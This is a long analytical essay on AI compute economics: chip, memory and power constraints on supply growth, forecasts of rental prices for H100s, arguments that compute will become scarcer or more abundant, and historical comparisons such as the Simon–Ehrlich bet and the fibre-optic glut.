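AI chips could also replace phone chips on 2-nanometre wafers. Apple and other phone makers are moving to that process first, and AI chips will follow. Taking wafers from phones again might keep growth above 1.7 times a year for some time after 2027. TSMC may resist shifting all of this capacity to AI. Patel says it prefers to give wafers to makers of ordinary processors because it considers their business steadier.

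The installed stock of chips would slow down later than production. Suppose production has been tripling every year, no chips are retired, and production growth then drops to 1.68. Taking production in the last year of tripling as 1:

| | Production | Total stock | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of tripling | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.0 times |
| One year later | 1.68 | 3.18 | 2.1 times |
| Two years later | 2.82 | 6.00 | 1.9 times |
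| Three years later | 4.74 | 10.74 | 1.8 times |

After three years, the world has seven times as much compute as when the slowdown began, but only about a quarter of what it would have had if the tripling had continued.

Patel's figures for OpenAI show a similar pattern. He has its power capacity growing from 0.6 to 2 gigawatts in 2025, to more than 6 in 2026 and to about 12 in 2027. Annual growth in power falls from roughly threefold to twofold, but computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more computation per gigawatt.

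### Memory

Chip designers who obtain more wafers also need more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the generation arriving in 2026. Newer chips also use more HBM. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and the planned Rubin Ultra has about four times as much as Rubin.

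Falling sales of phones and laptops free some memory production for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop in shipments of consumer devices would free 7% of the world's ordinary memory, equal in data capacity to nearly 80% of 2026's demand for HBM. Because HBM takes about three times as many wafers for the same capacity, the freed wafers would yield only about 27% more HBM. They expect shipments to fall 10% to 15%, and a 10% drop would yield about 11% more.

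Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM now. HBM used to be much more profitable, but the price of ordinary memory has risen so far that its margins now roughly match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. AI companies will probably have to pay more for 2027 contracts. Patel said in March that memory makers would double or triple their prices again. According to the brokerage app Longport's summary of his interview, he expected memory to take 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

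Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space, and they cannot quickly move into other chipmakers' space because logic and memory fabs use different equipment. Dwarkesh's calculation does not include memory. If memory supply grows more slowly than the supply of wafers for processors, it will limit growth instead, and growth could fall below 1.7 times a year even if every other factor stays the same.

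### Longer waits for larger clusters

Epoch AI's analysis of lead times gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to get it. A developer can rent $10 million worth of compute within days, but getting $1 billion worth means buying chips and waiting about half a year. Spending $10 billion or more requires building a very large data centre and perhaps a power plant, and spending $300 billion requires building new fabs.

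Investors who are unsure of the returns will want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, and longer waits postpone that evidence. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made its estimate, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. That is 1.8 tenfold increases from $15 billion, so at a year of delay for each, shifting the schedule once would push the date back by less than two years. Epoch AI instead lets the delays accumulate from one round to the next, and estimates about 2035.

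The estimate depends heavily on investors waiting, but in 2026 they often did not. Nvidia signed orders that it could not cancel, and AI developers committed to buying compute years ahead. Companies further up the supply chain were more cautious. Patel says each supplier builds somewhat less than its customers ask for because it doubts their forecasts, and the shortfall grows from AI developers to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Long lead times then slow growth even when the final buyers are eager to spend.

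Lead times can also shrink. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, although similar projects usually take one to two years. Epoch AI accepts that the effect it estimates might be half as large, but expects a slowdown either way. There is no comparable shortcut for building new fabs, which become the constraint at the largest scales.

### What Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030

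Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 if somebody was willing to pay for it. That is some 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI considered limits from power, chips, data and the time signals take to travel between chips, and found that power and chips were the tightest.

For power, Epoch AI began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s in 2024. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that took 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that developers would double efficiency again by using 8-bit arithmetic, and that runs would last three times as long:

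power needed = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts. It expected a single site to have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a network of sites in different parts of the United States to have 2 to 45. The run would probably need several sites.

The same run needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate was 100 million available to a developer for training by then, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. It therefore expected power to run short before chips.

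The study assumed that data centre chips would take about 20% of advanced wafers, but AI's share of 3-nanometre production is already about three times that. Epoch AI had expected packaging and memory, not wafers, to limit production. By 2026 the packaging shortage had eased somewhat, memory remained short, and wafers had become the main constraint.

The run might still be possible with slower growth. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If that total grew by a factor of only 1.68 a year, it would reach about 159 million by the end of 2029. A developer with a fifth of them would have 32 million and could start the run with nearly two thirds of its chips. This is a pessimistic case, since growth in 2026 and 2027 should be faster.

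*AI in 2030* projects a larger run, with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, or about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP starting from Grok 4. On the same assumptions, the run would need about 50 million H100-equivalents, more than that developer would own. The report extrapolates growth of 2.3 times a year in installed computing capacity. It finds no strong reason for the trend to break before 2030, but lists chip supply and power among the most likely causes of a break. It projects that the largest training run will need about 10 gigawatts, but acknowledges that more than a few gigawatts might be impractical.

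### What electricity adds to the price of compute

Electricity is a small part of what an hour of compute costs. Epoch AI's 1,700 watts per H100 is a peak. Most data centres draw far less than their rated maximum on average: one large Virginia utility reports 60%. AI chips work harder than ordinary servers, so 80% is a reasonable figure, and it gives about 1.4 kilowatts. Epoch AI puts the price that data centres pay at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour:

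1.4 kW × $0.087 = $0.12 per hour

That is 5% of the $2.40 that an H100 cost to rent on a one-year contract in April 2026. If the chip drew its full 1,700 watts all the time, the share would be 6%. Similarly, Patel says that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of providing an H100-class chip from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

Tripling the price of electricity would add only about 24 cents an hour to the cost of running an H100, or 10% of April's rent. H100 contract prices rose much more than that between October 2025 and March 2026, so electricity can explain little of the increase.

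Owners can also afford expensive ways of generating power. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt to build, and Patel thinks buyers could pay up to $3,500 for a faster alternative. The extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $3,400 for an H100 at its peak draw. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about 8 cents an hour before interest, and the generator would probably outlast the chip.

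Power could become a larger part of the cost of compute if chips get cheap again. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of the chips. It expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because computation per dollar had been doubling every two years and computation per watt only every three. In 2026 chips became more expensive instead, which reduced power's share of the cost.

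### Whether there will be enough power

Electricity may be unavailable where a developer needs it, even if it is cheap. Grid operators must study each new connection, and new power plants in the United States recently spent an average of five years in the queue. Transformers can take up to two years to arrive. Transmission lines take longer than either of these waits and often meet local opposition.

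EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the US electricity industry's research institute prepared with Epoch AI, estimated that American AI data centres had 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and would have more than 50 by 2030, over 5% of the country's generating capacity. It projected that the largest single training run would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 by 2030. That is well below the 10 gigawatts in *AI in 2030*, which only extends the past trend.

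The EPRI projection may be too low. If, as Patel says, the industry is adding 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI chips a year and 70% of AI data centres are American, the United States would pass 50 gigawatts well before 2030. The grid also has to supply more than the chips use. Patel adds 20% to 30% for cooling and losses, and power plants need spare capacity for maintenance and breakdowns.

Developers have avoided the queue by generating power on site, usually from gas, but only three companies make the large turbines for the most efficient plants. Dwarkesh said in the interview that Elon Musk had found waits past 2030 for one kind of turbine blade. Patel replied that developers can use less efficient equipment, such as converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from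 data centres, and expects about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade to be on site.

An order for gas generators doesn't guarantee delivery, and the generators also need pipelines and air-pollution permits. But there is a precedent for fast construction: the United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 gigawatts a year. That pace would roughly power the chips the industry adds in 2026, but it would not support additions of 200 gigawatts a year.

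Much of the existing grid's capacity also sits idle for most of the year, because utilities build for the hottest hours. Patel estimates that adding enough batteries and backup generators to cover those peaks could free about 20% of the US grid, or roughly 200 gigawatts, for data centres, though he concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

Labour is harder to add. Up to 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt data centre that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 400,000 workers. Dwarkesh puts the number of electricians in the United States at around 800,000. Builders hope to need fewer workers on site by having factories, many of them in Asia, assemble whole rows of servers with the cooling and wiring already installed.

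Experts disagree about whether chips or power will run short first. Epoch AI's 2024 study predicted that power would, while Patel expects chips to. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that he asked the cloud companies that use his customers' chips about power. They told him that they had begun arranging it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. The cloud companies wanted TSMC to build more fabs, so they had a reason to play down other problems. TSMC also turned away orders, which is better evidence that chips were scarce.

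At the end of 2025, roughly 20% to 40% of the AI compute sold worldwide was not yet running. Unused chips should accumulate if power is the tighter constraint, but ordinary installation delays could account for most of them. When the stock of compute triples in a year, the newest 20% is less than two and a half months old and the newest 40% is less than six months old. Some cloud companies take six months to install their chips, according to Patel.

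Worldwide, chips were therefore probably a tighter constraint than power in 2026. Power can still determine where developers build and how soon a site opens, and it could become the main constraint if chip production grows faster than Patel expects. Even then, a developer willing to pay more has many ways to get electricity within two or three years, while a new advanced fab takes longer than that to obtain at any price.

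## The argument that compute will become much dearer

As AI models improve, an hour on the same chip produces more valuable work, so developers will pay more for it. Chipmakers can't quickly make enough chips to meet demand, so rents rise. Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, describes a world in which AI has automated software engineering by 2028 and an H100 rents for about $20 an hour. In August 2026 the rent was nearly $3.

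Compute will become much more expensive only if demand grows faster than supply, better models generate more revenue per chip, and higher prices add little supply. Chip owners must also receive much of that revenue, which is the weakest part of the argument.

### Whether demand is outrunning supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's newest chips could produce. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

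A chip first processes the whole prompt, which is mostly arithmetic, and then writes the answer, which mostly means waiting for data from memory. A rack of 72 chips can do the arithmetic for some requests while it fetches data for others, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace. For a GB200 rack handling B requests at once, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, Epoch AI calculates:

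time = the larger of 1.5B and (869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The 869 is mostly the time needed to read the model's parameters, which all the requests share. Output per second therefore rises as more requests run together, until B reaches about 870 and arithmetic becomes the limit. At that point the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI then compared its model with 111 real test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. After adjusting for this and some smaller factors, Epoch AI estimated 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

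Epoch AI estimated demand from how much heavy users consume. Meta's staff averaged about 1 million output tokens a day each, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million tokens from Kimi. If the 14 million or so software engineers who use AI every day all used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

The table shows when demand would overtake capacity if demand grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI's proxies suggest.

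| Prompt length (tokens) | Capacity (output tokens a second) | Overtaken if demand starts at 200 million | Overtaken if demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | After 4.3 years | After 18 months |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | After 3.2 years | After 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | After 10 months | Already |

Coding agents typically send prompts of about 25,000 tokens, though long sessions can run to several hundred thousand. The shortage could therefore have begun in 2026 or be years away. The high estimate of demand is probably too high, since $300 is a spending limit, not an average, while the low estimate counts only software engineers. Epoch AI also found that the chips could serve all the tokens AI companies currently process if prompts were short or medium-length, so its case for a crunch depends on growth in demand and on longer prompts.

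The study covers only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it assumes that none of those chips are used for training or experiments. If half of all compute went to R&D, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, the two omissions would roughly cancel out.

Epoch AI leaves efficiency gains out of the comparison because they could raise or lower demand for large models. Better models attract new uses, but small models also take over work that used to need large ones. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, while spending on computers grew as a share of the economy. This supports the forecast that demand will rise, but it also shows that demand can rise for decades while prices fall.

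The rental market gives more direct evidence of a shortage. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in spring 2026, half the providers it asked had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in early September a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server, about 15% above the highest rent in its index, but found none. Export controls make China a special case, but elsewhere Anthropic rationed its models by cutting customers' quotas at peak hours.

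### Revenue and compute

Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and Dwarkesh expected it to reach $100 billion to $150 billion by the end of 2026. Leading developers' compute grows only about threefold. If both trends lasted another year, Anthropic would have about $1 trillion in revenue and would be earning 3.3 times as much from each unit of compute. Dwarkesh's accounting can be written as:

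revenue = compute × share used for inference × price of compute ÷ (1 − margin)

The margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the compute used to serve customers. Starting from a margin of 80%, Anthropic could earn 3.3 times as much per unit of compute if its margin rose to 94%, or if compute became 3.3 times as expensive and it passed the cost on to customers. Shifting more compute to inference would not be enough on its own, because if inference now takes 40% of Anthropic's compute, it would have to take 133%.

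Dwarkesh considers a margin in the mid-90s percent implausible, and he thinks developers would rather not take compute away from research. He concludes that if revenue keeps growing this fast, compute will have to become a lot more expensive. He also says there is no deep reason why revenue must keep growing tenfold.

The past year gives the conclusion little support. By Dwarkesh's figures, Anthropic's margin was 40% in 2025 and probably above 80% in 2026 for its Fable model. Compute costs therefore fell from 60% of revenue to 20%, which tripled the revenue from each dollar of compute. If that margin applied to the whole business, it would explain nearly all of the gap between threefold and tenfold growth. Compute became more expensive in 2026, but Anthropic's revenue could have grown almost as fast without the increase. Tripling revenue per dollar of compute this way again would require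 a margin above 93%, so Dwarkesh's argument is stronger for 2027 than for 2026.

An August 2026 interview with Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, gives similar figures per megawatt of data centre capacity. Compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. Patel thinks that could reach $70 million or $80 million, possibly more, by the end of 2027. A rise to $80 million would be only 1.6-fold, and some of it would come from newer chips that do more work per megawatt. Patel is cautious partly because developers have been holding back their best models for safety reasons, which lets competitors catch up with the models on sale.

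Dwarkesh thinks inference has risen to about half or more of OpenAI's compute, but Patel puts the usual share at 40% and expects it to fall, because developers will value the extra research more than the extra sales. If it fell to 30%, revenue per unit of inference compute would have to rise to 4.4 times its current level, rather than 3.3 times, for total revenue to grow tenfold.

### An engineer on a chip

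Dwarkesh gets his figure for the value of compute from a thought experiment. Suppose an AI system as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100. At current pay for engineers, he argues, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year:

$250,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $28.50 an hour

He calls this 15 times the current spot price, which implies a rent of about $1.90. That figure was roughly right in January 2026 but out of date by August, around when he was writing.

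| H100 rent | Dollars per hour | $28.50 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | 17 |
| Silicon Data, January 2026 | Just under 2 | 14 |
| One-year contract, April 2026 | 2.40 | 12 |
| Silicon Data, August 2026 | Nearly 3 | 10 |
| Median posted price, August 2026 | 3.38 | 8 |

The contract prices are the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' ranges, and the Silicon Data figures come from *Какая амортизация GPU?*. The "10x" in the essay's title fits the August rents better than the "15x" in its text.

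The result depends heavily on how much work one chip can do. A human engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so a chip that worked at human speed around the clock would do the work of more than four engineers. If the system needed ten H100s to do that work, each would be worth a tenth as much. In the interview with Patel, Dwarkesh instead supposed that a gigawatt could support a million office workers, each worth $100,000 a year. With 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, as in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, each H100-equivalent would be worth $12.70 an hour.

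A reader of Dwarkesh's essay objected that $250,000 a year is what the chip's work is worth, and that the rent depends on how that value is divided. If customers pay half of what the work is worth to them and the developer keeps a margin of 80%, an hour's work worth $28.50 leaves $14.25 for the customer, $11.40 for the developer and $2.85 for the chip's owner. An H100 doing an engineer's job would then rent for about the same price as it did in August.

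So far customers seem to have kept most of the value. Patel says, for example, that Meta and the trading firm Jane Street have earned far more from using Anthropic's models than Anthropic has earned from selling to them. But if several developers have models that can do the engineer's job and there are too few chips, the developers will bid against one another for them, and part of the developer's $11.40 will go to the chip's owner. SpaceX has already rented compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, well above the usual $10 million to $15 million.

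### How slowly supply responds

Economists measure how much sellers respond to price with the elasticity of supply. If a 10% higher price leads suppliers to provide 1% more chips, the elasticity is 0.1. The elasticity of demand measures how much buyers cut back: at an elasticity of 1, a 10% higher price reduces purchases by about 10%. If both elasticities stay constant, then:

change in price = (growth in demand ÷ growth in supply)^(1 ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity))

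The growth rates are those that would occur at unchanged prices. With Epoch AI's tenfold and 3.4-fold, the price after one year would be:

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | New price as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.3 |

The price of compute would rise tenfold within a year only if supply were inflexible and buyers were unwilling to cut back. If buyers cut back in proportion to the price, inflexible supply would multiply the price by 2.7 in one year and by about 7 in two. These multiples are probably too high, because some of the tenfold growth in tokens happened only because tokens were getting cheaper.

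Chip supply can't grow quickly because factories and their equipment take years to build. Dwarkesh and Patel estimated the return on expanding faster. About $6 billion of factory investment can produce a gigawatt of chips every year, and each gigawatt brings in about $100 billion a year in AI revenue. Over five years, the first gigawatt earns for five years, the next for four, and so on, which adds up to 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion. Even if other costs took half of that, the return would be more than 100 times the factory investment.

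Suppliers have started to respond. Patel says that earlier in 2026 people at Carl Zeiss did not expect to need to make enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, and that now they do. He thinks a $10 billion payment to Zeiss could speed things up if every other company in the supply chain expanded too, but he doesn't expect that in the next few years. He forecasts that the industry will add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029.

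Uncertainty about demand slows the response further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* mentions an economic model, GATE, in which the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls that result dubious because real investors don't know what returns they will earn, and a mistake on that scale would be enormously expensive.

Some kinds of supply can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful chip. But this was only one supplier, which had probably reserved its factory capacity long before, and some of the wafers might otherwise have gone into other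 AI chips. Higher rents also give owners a reason to keep old chips running longer, which adds supply without a new factory.

Most buyers may avoid the steepest increases for a while. A typical cloud company signs up a customer before it builds, because lenders want to see the contract. The customer therefore negotiates before the chips exist, when it can still go elsewhere. SpaceX could charge more because it had built first and had chips ready when others had none. Patel expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. That limit is about $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour at the density of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, and at most twice his estimate of current costs. But if OpenAI and Anthropic try to buy 70% or more of the world's new compute in 2028, he expects them to have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, or roughly two to five times the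 current cost.

### What many AI workers would be worth

An AI engineer running on a chip might be worth $250,000 a year, but if there were millions of them, each could be worth much less. Dwarkesh considers this objection for 10 million extra engineers and replies that economists call a similar argument about people the lump-of-labour fallacy. It assumes that the amount of work is fixed, so every newcomer takes someone else's job. In practice newcomers specialise and start businesses, and economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run.

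Readers of Dwarkesh's essay pointed out two differences between immigrants and AI systems. Unlike AI systems, immigrants spend their wages, which creates demand for other people's work. Immigration is also slow enough for people to change occupations, whereas a developer can copy an AI engineer onto every available chip at once. Dwarkesh concedes that the change might be too large and too fast for the usual rule to hold.

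The number of AI engineers could be much larger than 10 million. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Three times as many chips, each doing one engineer's job, would add 60 million AI engineers. If customers spent the same total on software as before, the amount of work would triple and its price would fall by two thirds, so each chip's work would be worth $9.50 an hour. That is still about three times August's rent, before the customer and the developer take their shares. The value would fall by less if customers spent more or moved chips into other occupations. One reader guessed that it could drop to $50,000 a year, or $5.70 an hour.

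Software may also be an unusually favourable example, because an AI system can write and test a program entirely on a computer. The same reader contrasted this with drug development, where AI could design a compound quickly but doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait for the results. Where slow physical steps limit output, extra chips add little, so nobody will pay an engineer's wage for them.

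Cheap open-weight models put pressure on developers' margins, but they also need chips. Patel says anyone can rent a rack of GB300s, download Kimi and sell its output for more than the rent. He thinks these sellers have already begun to push up the price of compute, though several readers expected open models to hold prices down. Competition from open models could therefore shift profit from developers to chip owners. It lowers the price of compute only if the open models do the same work with less compute.

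Dwarkesh expects high prices to drive out low-value uses such as AI-generated short videos. Whether that happens depends on how quickly those uses become more efficient. Suppose a video is worth 10 cents to its maker and takes one minute of chip time. At $3 an hour the compute costs 5 cents, but at $20 an hour it costs 33 cents, so the maker stops. If a better model takes a fifth of the time, the cost at $20 an hour falls to 7 cents and the video is worth making again. The uses most likely to disappear are those that require a frontier model but bring in little money.

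### The ceiling on the price

Nobody will keep paying more for an hour of compute than it is worth to them. If the compute replaces a person, its value has a limit:

highest rent per chip = cost of the human work ÷ number of chips needed to do it

A better model raises this ceiling if it does more valuable work or needs fewer chips, while cheaper human labour or a cheaper rival method lowers it.

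The market rent can be far below the ceiling, because it depends on the least valuable use that still gets chips. Suppose there are 20 million chips, with enough engineering work worth $28.50 an hour to occupy 5 million of them, and the best use for the rest is worth $4 an hour. If owners compete for tenants, all the chips will rent for about $4. The rent can approach $28.50 only when there is enough engineering work for nearly all the chips. Anthropic could therefore earn several times what it paid for compute in 2026, because the buyers who set the price were earning less from theirs.

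Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to the price when AI can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, describes the amount of each kind of work that gets done as:

work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that the stock of compute, Q, keeps growing. He then asks how a competitive economy would divide people and compute among these kinds of work.

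Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless they grow too or become infinitely valuable. Producing energy is one of his examples. In the long run the economy uses compute for all of these, since the number of people is limited. If every task is a bottleneck, total output becomes:

output = A × (Q + compute needed to replace all human workers)

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, and in a competitive market it is also the price of compute. A worker earns A times the amount of compute needed to replace them. In this model, the price settles at A rather than rising without limit, even though AI can do everything. Owners of compute get richer by owning more of it.

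Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each replaceable by one chip, and a chip rents for $20,000 a year. With 100 chips, total income is $4 million and the workers receive half. With 900 chips, total income is $20 million and the workers receive 10%, although the rent per chip and each worker's pay are still $20,000. As the number of chips grows, compute's share of income approaches 100%.

Before the economy reaches this point, the price of compute depends on what is holding back automation. If AI systems can already do the work but there are too few chips, the first chips go to the most valuable tasks and later ones to less valuable ones, so the price falls as chips are added. If there are plenty of chips but AI systems cannot yet do some kinds of work, an advance in algorithms can suddenly create a valuable new use for chips, and the price can jump. Dwarkesh's forecast therefore requires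 a series of such advances, each raising the value of a chip by more than new supply lowers it. This could happen over the next few years, but the jumps stop once AI can do every kind of work.

Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. Improving technology then keeps raising output per unit of compute. His equations imply that the price of compute, measured in the goods it can buy, also rises indefinitely, and the ceiling rises with it.

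The model cannot give a price for any particular year. Its long-run results require compute to grow without limit. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, counting energy as part of compute where necessary. If land or another resource became scarce, its owners would receive part of the income.

### Who gains if compute is dear

Companies that already own chips gain immediately. Patel says SpaceX can recover the full cost of its hardware in about a year at the rents Anthropic and Google pay. Their suppliers gain next. Memory makers have raised prices quickly, while TSMC has raised them slowly. Eventually, higher costs at each stage leave less profit for the companies that rent out the finished machines.

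The developers with the best models also gain relative to their competitors, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. A new company with no revenue would find it much harder to catch up if it had to rent compute at the prices they pay.

Dwarkesh adds that expensive compute would make customers more willing to pay for the best model. He cites the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to two goods makes the better one cheaper relative to the other. Suppose a basic model costs $1 per job and a better one $3, and each job also needs an hour of compute. The better model costs three times as much before compute is included, but that ratio shrinks as the price of the hour rises.

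| Compute per hour | Basic model, total | Better model, total | Better model costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $3 | $5 | 67% more |
| $20 | $21 | $23 | 10% more |

If the better model also needs less compute, its advantage is larger still. If it finishes a job in one hour that takes the basic model two, it saves the customer $2 of compute at the lower price and $20 at the higher one, and its developer can charge the customer most of that saving.

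The effect reverses if the better model needs much more compute. If it took three hours per job and the basic model took one, the totals would be $63 and $21 with compute at $20 an hour, and most customers would choose the basic model for any job it could do. Readers of Dwarkesh's essay made this case for small open-weight models, and others replied that a weak model will fail at some tasks however many times it tries. Expensive compute would therefore help the leading developers most on hard tasks, where customers have no cheaper model to switch to.

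## The argument that compute will become abundant

Four mechanisms could make compute abundant. They work at very different speeds, so a forecaster can believe in all four and still expect compute to be expensive in 2028. High prices can draw in new supply and substitutes. Investors can build too many data centres, go bankrupt and leave cheap chips behind. Better software and hardware can get more work out of each chip-hour. Eventually, robots might build chip factories and power plants with little human labour.

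### High prices and new supply

When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look harder for more of it, for substitutes and for ways to use less. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet on this argument against Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who expected a growing population to run short of natural resources. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

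The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the metals had lost more than half their value.

Later analyses found that Ehrlich would have won the bet over some other decades, such as the ten years from 2000, when Chinese construction pushed up metal prices. Simon's win is therefore weak evidence that scarcity always ends within ten years, but it does show that a confident forecast of rising prices can be badly wrong.

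The outcome of a similar bet on compute would depend on what the two sides agreed to measure. A bet made in October 2025 that one-year H100 contracts would get cheaper was losing by March 2026, although the price of getting an answer of a given quality had almost certainly fallen.

Chips are harder to replace than metals. Many countries mine copper, scrap dealers recycle it, and manufacturers can often use aluminium or glass fibre instead. A developer that cannot get Nvidia's chips can try Google's or Amazon's, but TSMC makes most of those too, using machines that only ASML sells. Supply is slow to expand for both metals and chips. A new mine can take ten years or more to open, and a new advanced fab takes four to five years including permits. Simon's bet on metal prices ran for ten years. A fab that TSMC decided on in 2026 would start production around 2030 or 2031, so his argument is little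 help in predicting chip prices before then.

Extra supply also may not bring the price back to where it started. If TSMC builds more fabs only because buyers pay more, the price has to stay high enough to justify the next fab. Compute becomes cheaper than before only if suppliers find cheaper ways to produce it, demand weakens, or suppliers build too much.

### The fibre-optic glut

American telecom companies built too much in the late 1990s. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, they laid $90 billion worth of fibre-optic cable between 1997 and 2001, containing about 39 million miles of fibre. At the same time, new equipment let each fibre carry many colours of light at once, each with its own data.

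In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that the length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold over the four years to the end of 2001 and that new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. His figures for the different kinds of traffic show why demand grew so little. In the table, total traffic at the end of 1997 is set to 1.

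| Traffic | End of 1997 | Growth per year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 0.10 | 100% | 1.60 |
| Private data lines | 0.45 | 40% | 1.73 |
| Voice calls | 0.45 | 10% | 0.66 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 3.99 |

Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. If it had doubled every four months, it would have grown 4,096-fold in four years, and total traffic would have grown about 410-fold. A 500-fold increase in capacity would then have been about right. Internet traffic was growing quickly, at 100% a year, but investors overestimated the rate and applied it to the whole network.

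By April 2001 companies were using less than 3% of the long-distance network's capacity, according to an estimate that the Dallas Fed cites. This figure overstates the waste because it ignores peak hours. Network planners usually add capacity once peak use reaches 70%, as Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* explains, so average use is low even on a well-planned network. Companies also swapped and leased capacity among themselves, which made their networks look larger than they were. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that the excess was in these swaps and leases, not in the physical networks.

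Bandwidth became much cheaper, whatever the true size of the glut. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reports figures from the research firm TeleGeography showing that prices between major cities in the United States and Europe fell about 70% a year for three years, or about 97% in total. Light Reading, citing the same firm, reports a smaller fall on long-haul routes of 70% over two years, or about 45% a year.

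Cheap bandwidth did not lead companies to build more of it. Beckert (2002) reported in *Bandwidth price collapse* that network construction had stopped by August 2002. Shipments of new fibre fell 47% between 2001 and 2003, but fibre makers closed only 10% of their manufacturing capacity, according to *Fiber industry still in turmoil* (2004). Laser Focus World's *Optical Fiber Market Still Out of Balance* reports that the price of ordinary fibre fell from $35 to $15 per kilometre over the same period.

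AI companies could not build 500 times too much compute in four years, because there would not be enough wafers and EUV machines. A glut of chips would have to come mainly from demand falling short of forecasts, or from software that multiplied the output of existing chips, as the new optical equipment multiplied the capacity of existing fibre.

### The debt sell-off of autumn 2026

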